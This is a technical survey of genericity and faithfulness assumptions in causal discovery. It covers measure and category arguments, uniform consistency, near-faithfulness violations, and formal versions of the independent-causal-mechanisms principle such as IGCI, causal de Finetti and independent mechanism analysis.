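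A count of this kind applies to one mechanism at a time. Across all mechanisms, the exceptions can include every cause distribution. With normal noise, the mechanism X + X³ permits a reversed post-nonlinear fit if X + X³ is normal. For any cause with a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, some increasing function makes it normal, and using that function as the mechanism also permits a reversed fit. Such a match between a cause distribution and a mechanism is rare.

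Baire category, the topological alternative, uses closeness instead of perturbations. A set, such as the integers on the real line, is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points of the set. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is meager, and mathematicians call the complement of a meager set typical. Boeken and colleagues prove that among all distributions compatible with a given graph, the unfaithful ones are nowhere dense. They place no restriction on the form of the mechanisms, and they measure distance by total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event.

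Their proof first shows that the set of faithful distributions is open. If every distribution in a sequence has a certain independence, the limit has it too, so any distribution close enough to one without that independence also lacks it. They then find a faithful distribution close to an unfaithful one by taking another model that has the missing dependence and mixing a small fraction λ of each of its mechanisms into the corresponding original mechanism. The resulting dependence is determined by a polynomial in λ that is not zero everywhere, so it is present for all sufficiently small positive λ. In the exercise example, the dependence would appear if exercise had no direct effect on weight in a small random fraction of people.

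The result depends on how we measure the distance between distributions. Under weak convergence, two distributions are close if they give similar averages for bounded continuous functions. Suppose we round everyone's appetite score to three decimals and encode their exact amount of exercise in the later digits. The scores barely change, but the new score determines exercise, so exercise and weight are independent given appetite. Distributions with this independence therefore lie arbitrarily close to every distribution, whereas under total variation they are nowhere dense. Boeken and colleagues recover their result for weak convergence by requiring conditional densities that are bounded and cannot change too abruptly, which rules out this kind of encoding.

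A set can also be large in the sense of category but small in volume. If we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and surround the first with an open interval of length 0.005, the second with one of length 0.0025, and so on, halving each time, the intervals form an open set that comes arbitrarily close to every point but has a total length of at most 0.01. The remaining points are nowhere dense, yet they fill at least 99 per cent of the unit interval. So a proof that faithful distributions are open and dense does not show that a randomly drawn one is likely to be faithful. For conditional exponential families that meet some regularity conditions, Boeken and colleagues prove both that the faithful parameters are open and dense and that a randomly drawn parameter is likely to be faithful, provided that at least one faithful parameter value exists.

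Each of these notions is relative to a class of models, so a set that is negligible in a large class may make up all of a smaller one. Linear relations between normal variables are rare exceptions among additive noise models, but they are the only members of a class that allows only linear relations and normal variables.

### Probability under a prior

None of the definitions so far gives the probability that a real system is exceptional. That requires a prior, meaning a probability distribution over systems. If a prior over (a, b, c) has a density, it assigns probability zero to every set of zero volume, so the theorems of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines and of Meek imply that exceptional systems have probability zero. A prior without a density can assign positive probability to a set of zero volume. For example, if we think that a regulating process has adjusted c to offset ab in one system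 out of ten, the surface c = −ab has probability 0.1 even though it has no volume. The theorems give no reason to prefer one kind of prior to the other.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Even under a prior with a density, parameters can fall close to the surface c = −ab. If c is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, it falls within 0.1 of −ab with probability of about 10 per cent for almost any a and b in that range. This matters in finite datasets because the standard error of a sample correlation near zero is roughly 1/√n for n observations, so we cannot tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero with far fewer than 10,000 observations.

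*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) examines what this means for statistical guarantees. In its main example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for unobserved common causes. If Z affects X with strength 0.9 and Y with strength −0.8, and X affects Y with strength 0.72, the effects cancel and X and Y are uncorrelated. Faithfulness rules out this cancellation, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness and finds no correlation can conclude that smoking does not cause the disease. If there is a correlation, the analyst draws no conclusion.

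This procedure is pointwise consistent, which means that for each faithful system, the probability of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as the sample grows. However, the sample size needed depends on the system, which the analyst is trying to identify. A uniformly consistent test would have a single sample size that kept the error small for every faithful system whose effect exceeds some chosen minimum. Robins and colleagues prove that if Z is unobserved, no test that ever reaches a conclusion can be uniformly consistent.

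Suppose the effect of smoking stays at 0.72 and the path through Z has strength −0.72 + 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For every n the system is faithful, but the correlation is about 1/n, which is too small to detect with n observations. A test that correctly returns "no effect" when the correlation is zero will usually return it here too. Larger samples do not remove the problem, because for every sample size there is a faithful system so close to cancellation that the test will usually miss the correlation.

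Without faithfulness, even pointwise consistent tests do not exist. Robins and colleagues also identify cases with uniform guarantees, including randomised experiments and observational studies in which the analyst observes Z, Z takes only finitely many values, and the time order is known. If the order is unknown, the negative result applies even without hidden common causes, as Spirtes and Zhang (2014) report in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*. The exercise example shows the difficulty, because the wrong graph continues to pass the tests when c = −0.3 + 1/n.

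A Bayesian still converges on the truth if the prior is fixed, has a density, and gives the true graph positive probability. Robins and colleagues find that if the prior can change with the sample size, convergence depends on how probable confounding is relative to the number of observations.

### The volume of near-violations

Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed a stronger assumption that restores uniform guarantees for linear models with normal noise. For a threshold λ, strong faithfulness requires every partial correlation (the correlation of two variables given others) to exceed λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. This excludes a neighbourhood of positive volume around each unfaithful surface.

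Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often random models come close to violating faithfulness. They generated 10,000 random causal graphs for each combination of graph size and density, drew each path strength uniformly between −1 and 1, and gave all noises unit variance. They then computed every partial correlation and counted the graphs with at least one nonzero partial correlation below λ in absolute value. Although exactly unfaithful models have probability zero in this simulation, the share of such graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each was nearly 100 per cent for λ = 0.1, about 90 per cent for λ = 0.01 and about 70 per cent for λ = 0.001. By the 1/√n rule, these thresholds correspond roughly to 100, 10,000 and a million observations.

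The share of nearly unfaithful models depends heavily on the shape of the graph. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on this share for three types of graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 9 per cent for a tree and 37 per cent for a single loop (ignoring the arrows' directions). It exceeds 99.9 per cent for a graph in which one variable affects another through eight separate intermediates. Each additional route between two variables creates more ways for paths to cancel.

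Some of these near-violations are harmless, because missing a very weak arrow may not matter much. To separate weak arrows from cancellations, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with all path strengths at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This removed a large part of the near-violations in trees, where only weak arrows can produce small correlations. It made almost no difference in graphs with many parallel routes and helped little in dense random graphs.

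These figures are not error rates, because a model counts as nearly unfaithful if a single correlation is too small, and that may cause only one wrong arrow in an otherwise correct graph. The figures also depend on the choice of a uniform distribution for path strengths. All the unfaithful surfaces pass through the point where every strength is zero, so a prior that favours weak effects would raise the figures and one that favours strong effects would lower them. Uhler and colleagues note that methods that fit whole models by penalised likelihood do not need strong faithfulness. Those methods need a different condition, and how often it holds was an open problem. Spirtes and Zhang weaken strong faithfulness and keep the uniform guarantees, but their procedure must sometimes leave a question undecided.

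The same dilemma arises for assumptions other than faithfulness. An assumption that excludes only exact coincidences rules out almost no models, but it gives no guarantee for any particular sample size. Also excluding models within some margin of a coincidence can provide such a guarantee, but this may rule out most models.

### Two recent definitions

In recent theorems about models with hidden variables, the meaning of "generic" depends on the model class. Tramontano, Drton and Etesami (2024), in *Parameter identification in linear non-Gaussian causal models under general confounding*, study linear models whose noises may share hidden common causes, which can affect them in any way, including nonlinearly. For example, a cigarette tax affects smoking, smoking affects birth weight, and hidden factors affect both smoking and birth weight. The effect of smoking on birth weight equals cov(tax,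 weight)/cov(tax, smoking), which is defined unless the tax has no effect on smoking. Tramontano and colleagues therefore exclude a set of path strengths with measure zero.

The noises need a separate condition because their distributions have no finite list of parameters. The condition is that if two weighted sums of the noises are independent, then no noise appears in both, and no noise in one shares a hidden cause with a noise in the other. Like faithfulness, this excludes independences that the graph does not account for. The condition fails, for example, when the noises are V₁ + V₂ and V₁ − V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are independent and each is the cube root of a standard normal variable. These two noises are dependent, but their sum and difference are independent of each other.

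To show that such cases are rare, Tramontano and colleagues summarise each distribution by its cumulants, which are numbers, such as the variance, computed from its moments. For p variables, cumulants up to some order no higher than 2(p + 1) are enough. The cumulants of the exceptional distributions then form a set of measure zero. Measure zero refers here to the finite list of cumulants, because the space of all distributions has no standard measure of volume.

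The same condition can fail everywhere in a narrower class. Suppose one hidden cause acts linearly on three otherwise independent noises N₁, N₂ and N₃, with strengths 1, 2 and 3. The hidden cause cancels out of 3N₂ − 2N₃, so this combination is independent of N₁, which the condition forbids. A similar combination exists for any other strengths. Tramontano and colleagues give an example of this type and show that adding a second hidden cause of N₁ and N₂ removes the problem for almost all strengths.

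Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, consider binary hidden variables that influence one another and produce the observations. For a given true graph, their model is generically identifiable if the parameters that permit a spurious solution have measure zero. A solution is not spurious if it differs from the truth only in the order of the hidden variables or in having a different graph that implies the same independences. Zhang and colleagues describe excluding these parameters as no more restrictive than assuming faithfulness. They also assume faithfulness for the hidden variables, so they exclude the measure-zero set in addition to the unfaithful distributions.

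The theorem requires that each hidden variable affect enough observations and that no hidden variable affect every observation that another affects. Without the second condition, there is a counterexample with four hidden and twelve observed variables.

In this example, the hidden variables are skills and the observations are answers to test questions. Three questions require only skill A, three require both A and B, and skills C and D have three questions each. No question tests B without A. If we swap the labels "has B" and "lacks B" for every student who lacks A, we can adjust the parameters of the three questions that need both skills and get exactly the same distribution of answers. We assume that students with both skills do best on those questions, and the swap doesn't change this because it only affects students who lack A. We could detect the swap with a question that tested B alone,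 because among students without A, those labelled as having B would do worse on it than those labelled as lacking B.

The swap works throughout a region of parameter values with positive volume, so it does not depend on any exact relation between the parameters. A small change to them does not restore identifiability, and drawing them at random does not avoid the problem.

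## The principle of independent causal mechanisms and its exact versions

The main justification for genericity conditions is the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM). Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe a causal process as a set of autonomous modules, one mechanism for each variable, that "do not inform or influence each other". With two variables, the modules are the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect from the cause.

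The principle makes two claims. The first, about influence, is that changing one mechanism does not change the others. This is called autonomy, and predictions about interventions already assume it. The second is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. For example, a complete list of station altitudes does not help us work out how fast air cools with height.

One part of a causal system can carry information about another without influencing it. Suppose an engineer designs one machine to cut rods to about 50 mm and another to work best when polishing rods of that length. Replacing the cutter does not change the polisher, but anyone who knows the settings of one can guess the settings of the other. Genericity conditions rely mainly on the claim that the parts contain no information about each other, because they exclude parts that match, even if someone could change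 each part separately.

Both claims are about the distributions p(a) and p(t | a), not the variables altitude and temperature, which are strongly dependent. In a single system, however, both distributions are fixed, and statistical independence is defined only for things that vary. Each exact version of the principle must therefore define "independent", and the versions differ in what they require of the system.

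### Woodward on causal asymmetry

A similar idea appears in a philosophical puzzle about explanation. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height, even though either can be calculated from the other given the angle of the sun. James Woodward returns to this puzzle in *Flagpoles Anyone?* (2022), drawing on machine-learning work on inferring causal direction and using two independence conditions. Variable independence requires that the separate causes of an effect be independent of one another. Value-relationship independence requires that the value of a cause be independent of the relationship between the cause and its effect.

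Suppose half of all flagpoles are 5 metres tall and half are 10 metres. Whatever the height of the pole, the sun is equally often at an angle that makes the shadow as long as the pole and at one that makes it half as long. The shadows are then 2.5, 5 or 10 metres long. Height and angle are the causes of shadow length, and they are independent, as variable independence requires. Shadow length and angle are dependent, because 10-metre shadows occur only when the sun is at the lower angle.

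In the same example, the other condition, value-relationship independence, holds only from height to shadow. In that direction, the relationship is "multiply by 1" or "multiply by ½", and both are equally common for short and tall poles. From shadow to height, it is "multiply by 1" or "multiply by 2", and the shadow's length gives information about which applies. A 10-metre shadow always goes with 1, and a 2.5-metre shadow always goes with 2.

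This is close to the claim about information, but in the flagpole example the relationship varies from case to case because the sun moves, so ordinary statistical independence is enough. The claim about information is also supposed to hold for a relationship that never varies. The counterpart of the claim about influence is modularity, which Daniel Hausman and Woodward defended in 1999.

### Algorithmic independence

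The most general version measures information by the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer. A million zeros have low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The information that two strings share is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

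I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, apply this measure to distributions. They postulate that, in the true causal direction,

K(p(cause, effect)) = K(p(cause)) + K(p(effect | cause))

up to a constant that does not depend on the distributions. In other words, the cause distribution and the mechanism share no information, and the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of a description of each. With more variables, the right-hand side is a sum over all mechanisms. Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx had proposed the same rule earlier.

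The argument for the postulate is that shared information needs a causal explanation. If two texts contain the same long, complex passage, somebody probably copied it. Complexity matters because two people could independently write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π, which a short program can print. We can think of the cause distribution as a property of a source that emits values, and of the mechanism as a property of a machine that processes them. The values that pass from source to machine do not explain why the designs of the two should resemble each other. If the designs share information, some further link must exist, such as a common engineer.

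For an example, suppose that a heater is on in half of all rooms. Temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, around 22 degrees where the heater is on and around 16 where it is off. The cause distribution is a fair coin, and the mechanism needs three numbers: the midpoint μ = 19, the half-distance λ = 3 and the spread σ = 2. Now reverse the arrow. The distribution of temperature has two humps, and describing it takes all three numbers. The reversed mechanism is the probability that the heater is on at temperature t,

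P(on | t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λ(t − μ)/σ²)),

which needs μ and λ/σ². If the three numbers have long and unrelated decimal expansions, the true model takes three numbers to describe and the reversed one takes five. The two parts of the reversed model share μ and λ/σ², so the postulate rejects this direction. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that we could reject it without looking at the alternative. If somebody changed the steepness of the reversed mechanism and kept the two-humped distribution, the temperatures of heated rooms would no longer be normal.

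The same counting shows that the method cannot tell cause from effect when the relation is linear and the variables are normal. The true model has five parameters: the mean and variance of the cause, and the slope, intercept and noise variance of the mechanism. The reversed model also has five, and each set determines the other. If the five true parameters are unrelated, five numbers of the same precision describe the reversed model without redundancy, so its two parts share no information beyond a constant. This case is therefore an exception under algorithmic independence, as it is for additive noise models.

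Description length in the wrong direction is at most twice that in the true direction, again up to constants. Janzing and Schölkopf construct systems that reach this limit. One random string of n bits fixes the cause distribution and another fixes the mechanism, so the true model takes 2n bits. The effect distribution and the reversed mechanism each depend on both strings, so describing them separately takes 4n bits. More generally, N possible cause distributions and M possible mechanisms can give N × M possible effect distributions, so the effect distribution is usually more complex than the cause distribution.

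The postulate applies to distributions. The algorithmic Markov condition, a related rule for the observed data themselves, does not give a direction between two strings x and y, because K(x) + K(y | x*) equals K(y) + K(x | y*) up to a constant, where x* and y* are the shortest programs for x and y. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) therefore combines the condition with the independence of mechanisms, and infers the direction whose two factors have the smaller total complexity. Janzing and Schölkopf's version is stricter. If the factors share information in both directions, they reject both directions and suspect a hidden common cause, a selection effect or a causal cycle.

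This version is hard to use directly. No program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string. The probability that a coin lands heads may be a number with no finite description, and calling such a coin more complex than one with probability 1/π would be artificial. Describing probabilities only to a fixed accuracy avoids this, but the result then depends on the accuracy. "Up to a constant" also has a clear meaning only for sequences of ever more complex systems, so for a single system somebody has to decide how many shared bits are too many. Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge these problems and treat the complexity of the true distribution as a useful starting point. The other versions replace it with something we can calculate.

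### Causal de Finetti theorems

If mechanisms vary between environments, they become random quantities and can be independent in the ordinary statistical sense. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) use this to formalise the principle in *Causal de Finetti*. They start from Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable data, whose joint probability stays the same if we reorder the observations. By this theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no observations behaves as if a parameter θ were first drawn at random and a coin with bias θ were then tossed for each observation. Patients from one hospital are an example of exchangeable data, because the order of their records doesn't matter but they share the characteristics of that hospital.

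Guo and colleagues consider exchangeable pairs (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂), … of binary variables and add one condition, which must hold for every n:

(Y₁, …, Yₙ) is independent of Xₙ₊₁, given (X₁, …, Xₙ).

If X is a symptom and Y a diagnosis, this means that the symptom of the next patient tells us nothing more about earlier diagnoses once we know the earlier symptoms. The joint distribution then has the form

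p(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = ∫∫ ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, ψ) p(xᵢ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

Here θ sets the cause distribution, which is the frequency of the symptom in a hospital, and ψ sets the mechanism, which is how its doctors diagnose. The integral uses separate distributions, μ for θ and ν for ψ, so the two parameters are statistically independent. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2025) state that the condition on the data holds if and only if such independent parameters exist. We can therefore test this version of the principle by checking that condition.

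The theorem also lets us infer the causal direction, because the corresponding condition for the reversed arrow generally fails. Suppose 80 per cent of patients have a fever in half of the hospitals, and 20 per cent do in the other half. All doctors diagnose flu in 90 per cent of patients with a fever and 10 per cent of patients without one. We record two patients from each hospital. Once we know whether the first patient has a fever, knowing whether the second has one doesn't help us predict the first patient's diagnosis, as the condition requires.

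If the diagnosis caused the fever, the first patient's fever would be independent of the second patient's diagnosis, given the first patient's diagnosis. But among hospitals where the first patient was diagnosed with flu, the second patient has a 64 per cent chance of the same diagnosis if the first had a fever, and a 36 per cent chance if not. This is because a hospital whose first patient had a fever probably has many feverish patients. The reversed model therefore fails, even though each hospital contributes only two patients.

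In this example, only the cause distribution varies between hospitals. The identifiability result of Guo and colleagues requires the mechanism to vary too, but Reizinger and colleagues prove that, for two variables, variation in either one is enough. They call the two cases cause variability and mechanism variability. If neither varies, the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, the condition holds trivially in both directions, and the causal direction stays undetermined.

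The identifiability results also assume faithfulness, so they too have fine-tuned exceptions. Guo and colleagues prove their theorems for categorical variables, assuming no hidden common causes, and conjecture that the theorems extend to continuous variables. In a simulation with two samples per environment, the share of correct directions over 100 repetitions converged to 100 per cent as they increased the number of environments from 100 to 4,000. For graphs with three and four variables, they generated 10,000 and 100,000 environments.

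The theorem does not explain why θ and ψ should be independent. If hospitals in poor areas have both more feverish patients and less careful doctors, the parameters are dependent across hospitals and the condition fails, even though the causal direction is the same. Guo and colleagues leave correlated environments as a question for future work. The theorem also does not define independence for a system with only one environment, which is the usual case for two-variable methods.

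### Information-geometric causal inference

For a single environment, we can compare the shape of the cause distribution with the shape of the mechanism. Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) does this for variables without noise. Suppose that Y = f(X), where f is an increasing, invertible function from the interval [0, 1] onto itself, and p is the density of X. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) expresses the independence of p and f as

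∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The difference between the two sides is the covariance of the functions p and log f′ if we pick a point of the interval uniformly at random. The condition therefore requires that the cause be neither more nor less common where the function is steep. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) treats the equation as approximate.

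If f(x) = x² and X is uniform, then p(x) = 1 and both sides are the same integral, ∫ log(2x) dx = log 2 − 1, or about −0.307. The covariance is therefore zero.

In the other direction, the supposed cause Y has to produce X through g(y) = √y, whose slope is g′(y) = 1/(2√y). The density of Y is also 1/(2√y), because squaring crowds values together near zero, so Y is densest where g is steepest. The average of log g′ weighted by the density of Y is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307, and its plain integral is ½ − log 2 ≈ −0.193. The covariance is the difference between the two, exactly ½.

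This asymmetry is general. Since f rises by 1 over the interval, Jensen's inequality gives ∫ log f′(x) dx ≤ log ∫ f′(x) dx = 0. If the condition holds from X to Y, the average of log f′ over the density of X equals this integral, so it is also zero or negative. In the other direction, the average of log g′ over the density of Y has the opposite sign, so it is zero or positive, while the plain integral of log g′ is zero or negative. The covariance between log g′ and the density of Y is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if f is the identity. We can thus infer that X causes Y if the average of log f′ over the observed points is negative. To estimate this average, we sort the points and average the logarithms of the slopes between neighbours.

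We can also state the condition as a sum. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and here we measure the distance from the uniform distribution. If p and log f′ are uncorrelated, then

distance of p(y) = distance of p(x) + distance of the output that f gives for a uniform input.

Under the condition, the irregularities of the cause and the mechanism add up to the irregularity of the effect. In the example, 0.307 = 0 + 0.307. For the reversed model, the sum would be 0.307 + 0.193 = 0.5, but X is uniform, so its distance is zero. The irregularities of the input and the mechanism cancel exactly. This additivity is also why the condition uses log f′, whereas Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the same asymmetry with the correlation between p and f′ itself.

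The method gives the wrong answer if the cause distribution happens to match the function. Let X have density 2x and again let Y = X². Y is then uniform, the average of log f′ is +0.193, and the rule gives Y as the cause of X. The error can't be detected from the data alone, because a uniform Y causing X = √Y gives the same joint distribution.

IGCI also depends on a reference distribution, which is uniform in these calculations. If somebody had recorded X² as the cause instead of X, its relation to Y would be a straight line and the method would give no direction. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* states the condition for a general reference density u, but the user still has to choose u. IGCI also requires that an invertible function connect the variables without noise, which *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) describes as a strong assumption.

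*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) reaches the same rule without assuming a zero covariance. It thickens the curve, places it on a fine grid, and assumes that, for each value of the cause, the effect is equally likely to fall in any cell the curve covers. Where the curve is steep, it covers many cells in a column, so each has a low probability. Comparing the probability of the data in the two directions then amounts to checking the sign of the summed log f′.

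### Group invariance

The condition for IGCI compares a system with an average over other systems. *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison the general definition of genericity. Its introductory example is a picture of a red triangle that partly covers a yellow square. The same picture could also show a yellow shape, cut out to fit, lying on top of a red one. The paper compares the two explanations by counting the straight lines on which the picture's edges lie. There are seven, four for the square and three for the triangle. If red is in front, the picture still has seven lines after the yellow square is rotated about its centre. If yellow is in front, rotating it by almost any angle breaks the alignment and adds at least two lines. The observed count is therefore typical under the first explanation and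 suspiciously low under the second.

The general version has three ingredients: a causal model in which a mechanism m acts on a cause x, a group of transformations g that could be applied to the cause, and a number C computed from the effect, called the contrast. The system is generic if

C(m x) ≈ average of C(m g x) over random g.

The group specifies which other causes would have been just as likely. If the cause is drawn from a distribution that the transformations leave unchanged, the ratio of the two sides averages one, so the condition holds on average. It holds closely for each system only if C varies little over the group, which Besserve and colleagues say is hard to prove in general.

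The trace method, an earlier technique for several variables at once, is a special case. Let the effect be Y = MX + E, where X is a vector with covariance matrix Σ, M is a matrix and E is noise. The group consists of all rotations of X, and the contrast is the average variance of the components of Y. Leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount to both sides, the condition is

τ(MΣMᵀ) ≈ τ(Σ) τ(MMᵀ),

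where τ is the trace divided by the dimension.

For example, let X have two components with variances 4 and 1, and let M double the first component and leave the second unchanged. The left side is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 and the right side is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The left side is larger because the mechanism amplifies the direction in which the cause varies most. Whether this is suspicious depends on how much the contrast varies over the group. Rotating the cause gives values between 4 and 8.5, so in two dimensions 8.5 is the largest possible value but not a very surprising one. In many dimensions, most rotations give values close to the average, so the same relative discrepancy would be strong evidence against the model.

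IGCI fits the same scheme. The contrast is the entropy of the effect, and the group shifts the cause along [0, 1], with values that leave at one end re-entering at the other. The entropy of Y is the entropy of X plus the average of log f′. A shift leaves the entropy of X unchanged, and averaging over all shifts replaces the average of log f′ with its integral over [0, 1], which gives the IGCI condition.

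Besserve and colleagues also use the scheme to check proposed solutions in models with hidden causes. If an algorithm wrongly cuts one cluster of data points in two, the line between the two centres runs in the direction in which each half is narrowest. Randomly rotating the centres destroys this alignment, so the solution is atypical. They simulated five clusters in 20 dimensions and computed the ratio of the contrast to its average for the solutions of two algorithms. The ratios stayed close to one when an algorithm found the true clusters and ranged roughly from 0.98 to 1.1 when it failed.

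How well the definition works depends on the choice of group and contrast. A contrast can detect only coincidences that affect its value, and a group that contains implausible transformations makes ordinary systems look atypical. Both choices require knowledge of the domain, so the framework makes the assumptions of each method explicit but does not remove them.

### Independent mechanism analysis

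Conditions on the cause distribution are less useful when the causes are hidden. In nonlinear independent component analysis, an unknown mixing function f produces the observations x = f(s) from independent sources s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and we can choose the scale on which we express each source. Gresele and colleagues prove that IGCI is insufficient in this setting. The Darmois construction always yields a spurious solution with uniformly distributed sources, which satisfies the IGCI condition exactly because a constant density is uncorrelated with every function.

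Their alternative, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), applies the idea within the mixing function. They illustrate it with several people talking at a party while microphones record the mixture. The principle as usually understood is that what people say is independent of the room and the microphones. IMA adds that the speakers' positions are not matched to one another or to the recording set-up. The influence of source i is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂sᵢ, which describes how all the recordings respond to a small change in that source. These vectors are the columns of the Jacobian matrix J of f, and the IMA condition is

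log |det J| = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ at every point s.

The determinant gives the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the columns, and the product of the lengths gives the volume of a rectangular box with the same edge lengths. The two are equal exactly when the columns are at right angles. In polar coordinates, for example, a distance r and a direction θ produce the position (r cos θ, r sin θ). The columns have lengths 1 and r, and both volumes are r. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side, averaged over the sources, is the IMA contrast. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the order or scale of the sources, which are harmless ambiguities.

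The condition rules out the Darmois construction for any number of variables, provided that at least two of the observations are dependent. The construction takes the variables one at a time, so its Jacobian is triangular. A triangular matrix with orthogonal columns must be diagonal, so each observation would depend on only one component and the observations would be independent, contrary to the assumption. This removes one of the two universal ambiguities, using a criterion that applies to the candidate model.

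Gresele and colleagues rule out the other universal ambiguity, the joint rotation of sources converted to normal variables, under two conditions. The true mixing function must be conformal, meaning that it preserves angles and stretches all directions equally at each point, and the rotation must mix at least one non-normal source with other sources. Conformal functions are a small subset of those that satisfy the IMA condition. Polar coordinates, for example, satisfy the condition but are not conformal.

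They do not prove that the condition makes the sources identifiable in general, but their simulations are encouraging. For 1,000 random conformal mixtures of two sources, the contrast of the learned Darmois solution was always clearly above zero. Penalizing the contrast when fitting models with five and seven sources brought the estimated sources closer to the true ones. The true mixtures in these main experiments satisfied the condition. When the mixing functions were neural networks, which satisfy it only approximately, the contrast of the true mixture grew with the number of layers but was still typically lower than the contrast of the Darmois solution.

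Spurious solutions remain for some mixing functions. Gresele and colleagues mention one for polar coordinates. Suppose the direction θ is uniform and the distance r is distributed like the length of a vector with two independent standard normal components. The position (x, y) then consists of two independent standard normal variables. We can explain the same data by sources r and θ with the polar mixing function, or by sources x and y with no mixing. Both explanations have independent sources and columns at right angles. This ambiguity is exceptional, since it disappears if the distribution of r changes slightly.

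*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives a family of such cases. Converting any independent sources to standard normal variables one at a time and then applying a rotation gives a mixing function that satisfies the IMA condition. Every other rotation fits the data equally well. For the full class of mixing functions that satisfy the condition, the paper proves only a weaker form of identifiability.

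*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues for the stronger result that independent sources and columns at right angles determine the sources up to order and scale, unless several of the sources are normal. The family of rotated solutions conflicts with this claim. If the mixing function converts two uniform sources to normal variables and then rotates them, neither source is normal, yet the rotation is undetermined. The exceptions also cannot depend on the source distributions alone, because whether a source is normal depends on the scale it is measured on, which the theory leaves open. A theorem of this kind would need a further assumption relating the mixing function to the sources.

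How well the principle of independent causal mechanisms supports the IMA condition is also debatable. Gresele and colleagues argue that if the direction of each source's influence were random, the directions would be nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, but about 0.7 in two. The condition also requires exact orthogonality, which is itself a coincidence that a small change would destroy. The mixture x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₁ + s₂ violates the condition, although it does not look contrived.

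Having many dimensions does not help if there are as many sources as observations, because the small overlaps between directions accumulate. For ten random directions in ten dimensions, the slanted box typically has around one per cent of the volume of the rectangular one. The argument from random directions works better when a few sources influence many observations.

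## From independent mechanisms to the exclusion of fine-tuned solutions

Theorists use the principle of independent causal mechanisms to dismiss the exceptions to identifiability theorems. For two variables, the argument runs as follows:

1. A spurious solution exists only if the cause distribution satisfies an equation that contains the mechanism.
2. Anyone who knew the mechanism would therefore know almost everything about the cause distribution.
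3. Nature sets the two independently, so neither contains information about the other.
4. The exceptional case therefore does not arise, and we can dismiss the spurious solution.

Hoyer and colleagues' differential equation supports step 1 only when the true mechanism has additive noise, which many real mechanisms lack. In *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, Janzing and Steudel (2009) drop this restriction and give step 2 an exact form.

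### Janzing and Steudel's bound

Suppose that X causes Y through any smooth mechanism p(y | x), and that an additive noise model X = g(Y) + M nevertheless fits in the wrong direction, with M independent of Y. Let ξ be the log density of the cause and μ the log density of M. We can then write the log of the joint density in two ways:

ξ(x) + log p(y | x) = log p(y) + μ(x − g(y)).

Differentiating and eliminating μ″, as in the derivation for additive noise, leaves

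ξ″(x) = −∂_x² log p(y | x) − (1/g′(y)) ∂_x∂_y log p(y | x).

This holds for every y, so we can pick a value y₀ where g′ is not zero. The mechanism and the number g′(y₀) then determine ξ″ everywhere. Integrating twice to recover ξ requires two constants. One is the slope ξ′(x₀) at some point x₀, and the other follows because the density integrates to one. The mechanism and the two numbers g′(y₀) and ξ′(x₀) therefore fix the entire cause distribution.

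Janzing and Steudel express this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity K and shared information I. For strictly positive, twice differentiable and computable densities,

I(p(x) : p(y | x)) ≥ K(p(x)) − K(x₀, ξ′(x₀)) − K(y₀, g′(y₀)),

up to an additive constant. The shared information is at least the complexity of the cause distribution minus the cost of the two numbers.

The argument allows almost any true mechanism, but it requires the wrong model to have additive noise. If the wrong model could be any structural causal model, the Darmois construction would supply one for every cause distribution, so there would be no equation to satisfy and the argument would fail at step 1.

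### How much the two parts share

Suppose the cause distribution is a mixture of ten normal distributions, which takes 29 numbers to describe: ten means, ten variances and nine free weights. If an additive noise model fits in the wrong direction, someone who knows the mechanism needs only two more numbers to describe the cause distribution, so the mechanism already contains the equivalent of the other 27. At 20 bits each, those amount to 540 bits, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the cause distribution and the mechanism had been set independently.

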